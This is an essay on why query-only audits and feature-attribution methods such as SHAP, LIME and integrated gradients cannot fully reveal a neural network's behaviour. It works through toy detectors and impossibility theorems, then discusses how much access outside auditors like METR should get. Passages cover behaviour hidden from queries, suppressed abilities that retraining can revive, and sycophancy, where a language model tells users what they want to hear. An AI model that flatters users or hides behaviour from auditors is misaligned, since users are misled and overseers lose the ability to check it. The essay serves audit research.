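In Warnecke and colleagues' comparison, LIME and LEMNA used 500 queries to explain each prediction of the PDF detector Mimicus+, whose 135 yes-or-no features allow 2^135 different inputs. More queries would reveal more of the detector's behaviour, but some facts about a network can't be learned from its outputs. Attribution scores also leave out information that the outputs contain, and using gradients doesn't recover it.

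### Rare patterns

Suppose the detector classifies any file as harmless if k particular features have one combination of values. A query that sets every feature at random has a 1 in 2^k chance of matching that combination.

| Features in the pattern | Chance per query | Chance that 500 queries hit it | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | Nearly 100% | 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 39% | About 3,100 |
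| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.05% | About 3.1 million |
| 135 | 1 in 4 × 10^40 | Practically zero | About 10^41 |

LIME's perturbed copies can be even less likely than random inputs to match the pattern, because LIME only removes features. If the pattern requires a script and the explained file has none, no copy will match it, however many LIME generates.

Queries can support the weaker claim that a behaviour is rare. If 500 random inputs show no sign of it, one can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in less than 0.6 per cent of inputs drawn the same way. This gives some reassurance about ordinary files, but malware authors look for the rare inputs that trigger the behaviour.

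With 135 yes-or-no features, 2^135 queries would cover every possible input, so the only limit is how many queries can be run. Continuous measurements have far too many possible values to test them all. As Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

One possible assumption is a cap L on how steeply the output can change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use it to test whether a model reacts to small changes in a feature. If n random queries move the feature by up to δ, they detect a reaction of size ε with a probability of

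1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92 per cent. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90 per cent. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so at the same rate 135 features would take about 10^54.

White-box access makes the search for rare behaviour more efficient. An auditor with gradients can use them to search for an input that makes the network fail, and Casper and colleagues report that this works much better on image models than unguided search. But failing to find such an input doesn't prove that none exists, and when a network is saturated, its gradients are too small to guide the search.

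The weights can provide proof. In the toy PDF detector, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, odd fonts (x3) have a single connection to the output, with a weight of 0.5. Anyone who can read that weight knows without querying the model that odd fonts add 0.5 to any file's score. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such thorough analysis is still an open problem for large networks, so in practice white-box access eases this limit but doesn't remove it.

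### Sequences longer than any tested

Recurrent networks have the further problem that a behaviour may appear only after many steps. Consider a small network that reads zeros and ones, starts with h_0 = 0 and computes

h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1} + x_t), output = ReLU(h_T − 50).

A recurrent network could read a sequence of zeros and ones, count the ones, and raise an alarm after the 51st. An auditor who tested every sequence of up to 50 steps, more than two quadrillion of them, would see the network output only zeros and might conclude that it never raises an alarm.

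Gradients of the output wouldn't help on those sequences, because the output unit is flat below its threshold. Reading the weights would help, since the −50 is in the output layer. In an LSTM with 300 cells, the counting might be spread across many weights, and the auditor would have to work out what they do together.

If a service accepts at most 200 steps, the auditor can at least test some sequences of that length, but without a maximum the auditor needs an assumption about the network's memory. For example, an auditor who knew the network behaved like a finite automaton with at most 52 states would, by a standard result about automata, only have to test sequences of up to 51 steps to find out whether it ever raises an alarm.

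### Two networks with identical outputs

Unlimited queries still wouldn't reveal how a network computes its outputs. Suppose the toy detector also receives a feature x4, which is 1 if the file is in a certain language. Here are two possible networks:

```
network A    f(x)
network B    f(x) + 0.8·ReLU(x4) − 0.8·ReLU(x4)
```

Network A doesn't use the language, while network B has two hidden units that detect it but whose effects on the output cancel. The networks give the same output for every possible input, so every black-box method produces the same explanation for both, apart from sampling error. Their slopes are also the same, so plain gradients and integrated gradients can't distinguish them either.

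An auditor with the weights can see the two extra units. Switching one of them off changes the suspicion score of a file in that language by 0.8. If the owner later retrains the network and the second weight drifts from −0.8 to −0.3, the score of every file in that language rises by 0.5, and no query to the old version could have revealed this risk.

Casper and colleagues recommend a related test for large models. Developers often train a model to suppress harmful abilities, but further training on a few examples can bring them back. An auditor who is allowed to retrain the model can find out whether the suppressed abilities are still there.

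Queries also can't show which part of a service produced a result. A malware scanner might compare each file with a list of known threats before passing it to a neural network. Queries can be used to explain the scanner as a whole, which may be all a customer needs, but the developer has to know which part caused an error. Casper and colleagues make the same point about the filters that companies place around their models.

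Their main example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To test whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics, an auditor with query access can only try examples. With access to the activations, the auditor can check whether a classifier can read the user's politics from them. If no classifier could, the model would have nothing to adapt to. In practice, though, a failed attempt may only mean the auditor tried the wrong kind of classifier.

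### The impossibility theorems

The main results of Bilodeau and colleagues concern whether a user who sees only a feature's attribution score, however it is computed, can tell how the output changes when that feature changes slightly. For instance, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would improve their chances.

The theorem covers SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score the method would give its own function alone. The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with some baseline values outside the range of changes in question. It also requires that the possible models include functions that behave in any way the user might want to test near the input and are piecewise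 linear with two pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second condition.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness fixes its score at f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. That depends on the function at only two points. The following three small networks all output 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1:

```
rising     x
falling    3x − ReLU(4x − 2)
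flat       2x − ReLU(2x − 1)
```

Every complete method therefore gives the feature a score of 1 in all three models. Yet increasing x from 1 to 1.1 produces outputs of 1.1, 0.9 and 1, respectively. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. This limits any rule that uses scores to tell whether a model's output rises or falls near the input. If the rule recognises every rising model at least 90 per cent of the time, it also mistakes some falling models for rising ones about 90 per cent of the time, so a user could do as well by guessing.

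White-box access doesn't remove this limit, since integrated gradients already uses the network's gradients. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the example, it gives the correct slopes of 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, but it can fail for larger changes.

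The theorem describes the worst case, and scores might be more reliable for a network trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For models of the form a·x^n − x with a random coefficient a, they give conditions under which the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, using small MLPs with ReLUs for the five tabular datasets and CNNs for the three image datasets. They asked whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

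SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. Sampling error probably doesn't explain SHAP's result on the tabular datasets, because most of them had about ten features, which form only about 1,000 coalitions, and KernelSHAP sampled 500.

None of this makes a SHAP score false. In the example with three networks, the score of 1 correctly measures how far the output moved between the baseline and the input, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what happens next. The clinical-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise made a similar mistake by treating Shapley values near zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect.

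### Substitutes and complements

As stated, the theorem doesn't cover Mimicus+, since a yes-or-no feature can't change a little. But equal scores can hide important differences there too. In the toy detector, the script (x1) and the action on opening (x2) are substitutes. Compare it with two other detectors:

| | Either is enough | Independent | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3 | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5·x3 |
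| Score of a file with all three features | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attribution to script, action, fonts | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Score without the script | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score without script and action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a baseline of zeros, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients both give the attributions in the third row. An analyst might want to know whether removing the script would bring the file below the alarm threshold of 0.75. It would for the last detector but not for the other two, which the analyst can learn from a single query but not from the attributions. Averaging over coalitions or along a path loses this information, so an analyst who cares about substitutes should look at the model's outputs as well as the attributions.

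*MinShap* (2026) shows the same problem in feature selection, where a coalition's payoff is how much it helps predict an outcome. In its example, a signal passes from X1 to X2 to X3 and then to the outcome, picking up noise at each step. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add nothing to the prediction. But averaging over all orders still gives X1 a Shapley value of 1/3 and X2 a value of 5/6, out of a total of 3.

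### Objections to Shapley values

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that Shapley values are a poor general measure of importance and that both marginal and conditional replacement have problems.

They also show that under conditional replacement, adding an exact copy of a feature changes the scores of the others. The toy detector can have this problem even with a baseline of zeros. Suppose it receives the action on opening in two columns that always match, and it adds 1 if the script or either copy of the action is present. Its output stays the same for every real file, but the script's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In an audit for discrimination, a sensitive feature's score could likewise depend on whether the auditor lists another feature that perfectly matches it.

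If a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. With values of 10, 1 and 1, the output is 10 and each feature scores 3.33. Another objection, from Kumar and colleagues, is that these equal scores are uninformative because one value is so much larger than the others. But replacing any of the three values with its average of zero would make the product zero, so equal shares are reasonable if the question is what happens when a feature is absent.

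They also borrow an example from the philosophy of explanation. A species of beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature as the cause because it is necessary, while either mutation can substitute for the other. For a beetle with one mutation, Shapley values with a baseline of zeros divide the credit equally between the temperature and the mutation. For a beetle with both, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The objection is strongest for the beetle with one mutation, since with both mutations the ranking matches people's preference, even though the values don't show the reason for it.

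Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, go further and call Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. They start from sets of features whose values, once fixed, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

Their example has four yes-or-no features. The output is 1 if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on, and 0 otherwise, so turning feature 1 on always gives 0. The prediction to explain is the output of 0 when all four features are off. With features 2, 3 and 4 off, the output is 0 whether feature 1 is on or off, so feature 1 is irrelevant to this prediction.

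Marques-Silva and Huang compute the Shapley values by averaging the output over all possible values of the absent features. Feature 1 scores 0.172 and each of the others scores −0.120, so feature 1, which is irrelevant, has the largest score in absolute terms. This happens because three of the 16 possible inputs produce a 1, and feature 1 is off in all three. Learning only that feature 1 is off raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

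They then checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 per cent of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature scored higher in absolute terms than a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in 10 per cent of individual predictions. An irrelevant feature had the single largest score in 1.9 per cent of functions and 0.16 per cent of predictions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of features.

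### Replies and repairs

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the possible defense that relevance and attribution measure different things, because it finds no interpretation of the scores in these cases that wouldn't mislead people. It also cites an earlier claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero.

The mathematical version of that promise still holds in the worked case. It requires a score of zero only if the feature makes no difference in any coalition, and the off switch does make a difference when the other features are unknown. But the critics are right about how people read the scores. Someone who asks why the output was 0 and sees the largest score next to feature 1 will wrongly take that feature as the reason.

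According to *Null importance* (2026), the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on how one defines the payoff of a coalition. That suggests keeping the Shapley formula and changing the payoff. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which continues the critics' line of research, takes a logic-based approach and proposes a new definition of SHAP scores that it says overcomes the reported flaws. It still advises against using existing SHAP scores where explanations must be rigorous.

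A different payoff could help. If a coalition receives 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 when it doesn't, feature 1 in the worked case scores 0 and the other three features score 1/3 each.

Such a payoff is hard to compute from queries because a guarantee covers every input that agrees with the coalition. For a coalition of 35 of the 135 features in Mimicus+, that is 2^100 inputs. Running 500 queries can't confirm the guarantee, though a single query can refute it. White-box access helps here, since Marques-Silva and Huang describe automated reasoning programs that work on the model itself, although they admit the computation can be very demanding.

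A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), claims that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its proof relies on equally good models that use the features differently, as two networks might with the two JavaScript counts in Mimicus+. A faithful ranking would then have to differ between the two networks. This is a problem for drawing conclusions about PDF malware in general, but much less of a problem for explaining one particular network.

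### Should auditors get more than queries?

A provider who controls the answers to queries can make the resulting explanations misleading. This is one of several reasons Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than query access. They also note that the choice of test inputs biases the results, and that queries reveal little about how to fix the problems an auditor finds.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should have outside-the-box access as well as white-box access. This covers training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results. For example, someone who knows which groups were missing from the training data knows where to look for bias, and access to the weights would not provide that information directly.

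Part of the argument for white-box access is that gradients allow better explanations of individual decisions. The deletion tests on MLPs support this, but the impossibility theorems weaken it, because integrated gradients has the same limits as SHAP. The stronger reasons are that white-box access lets auditors search for failures, switch off parts of the network and retrain it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* emphasises that queries carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access. It also argues that query results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee assumes the provider is honest.

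The main objection to deeper access is that a model or trade secrets might leak. A stolen model could harm the public as well as the company if criminals misused it. Casper and colleagues reply with three kinds of safeguards:

- **Technical:** auditors get "de facto white-box" access through an interface, and the model stays on the developer's servers. They could first develop their tests on a mock model with mock data.
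- **Physical:** auditors work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.
- **Legal:** confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues believe these measures can reduce the risk to about the level a company already accepts from its own employees. But the technical safeguards are not ready. Some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model, and Casper and colleagues describe designing a secure but flexible interface as an open research problem.

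### Access in October 2026

Outside auditors of the leading commercial models have mostly had to rely on queries, but by October 2026 at least one group had much more access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture.

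METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may publicly question the redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

The comparison is limited because a bank can't choose its regulator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the system is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant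 business with the companies they assess.

Other outside groups have less access. Reuters describes a three-tier system at Anthropic, in which the lowest tier covers narrow investigations and evaluators need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

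The ban on architecture details matters because relevance propagation requires knowing how the layers are connected, and so does tracing a mechanism like the two cancelling units in network B. An internal tool could run such computations without showing the details. These agreements also cover only the developers' own models, so an outside auditor of a bank's fraud detector still depends on what the bank allows.
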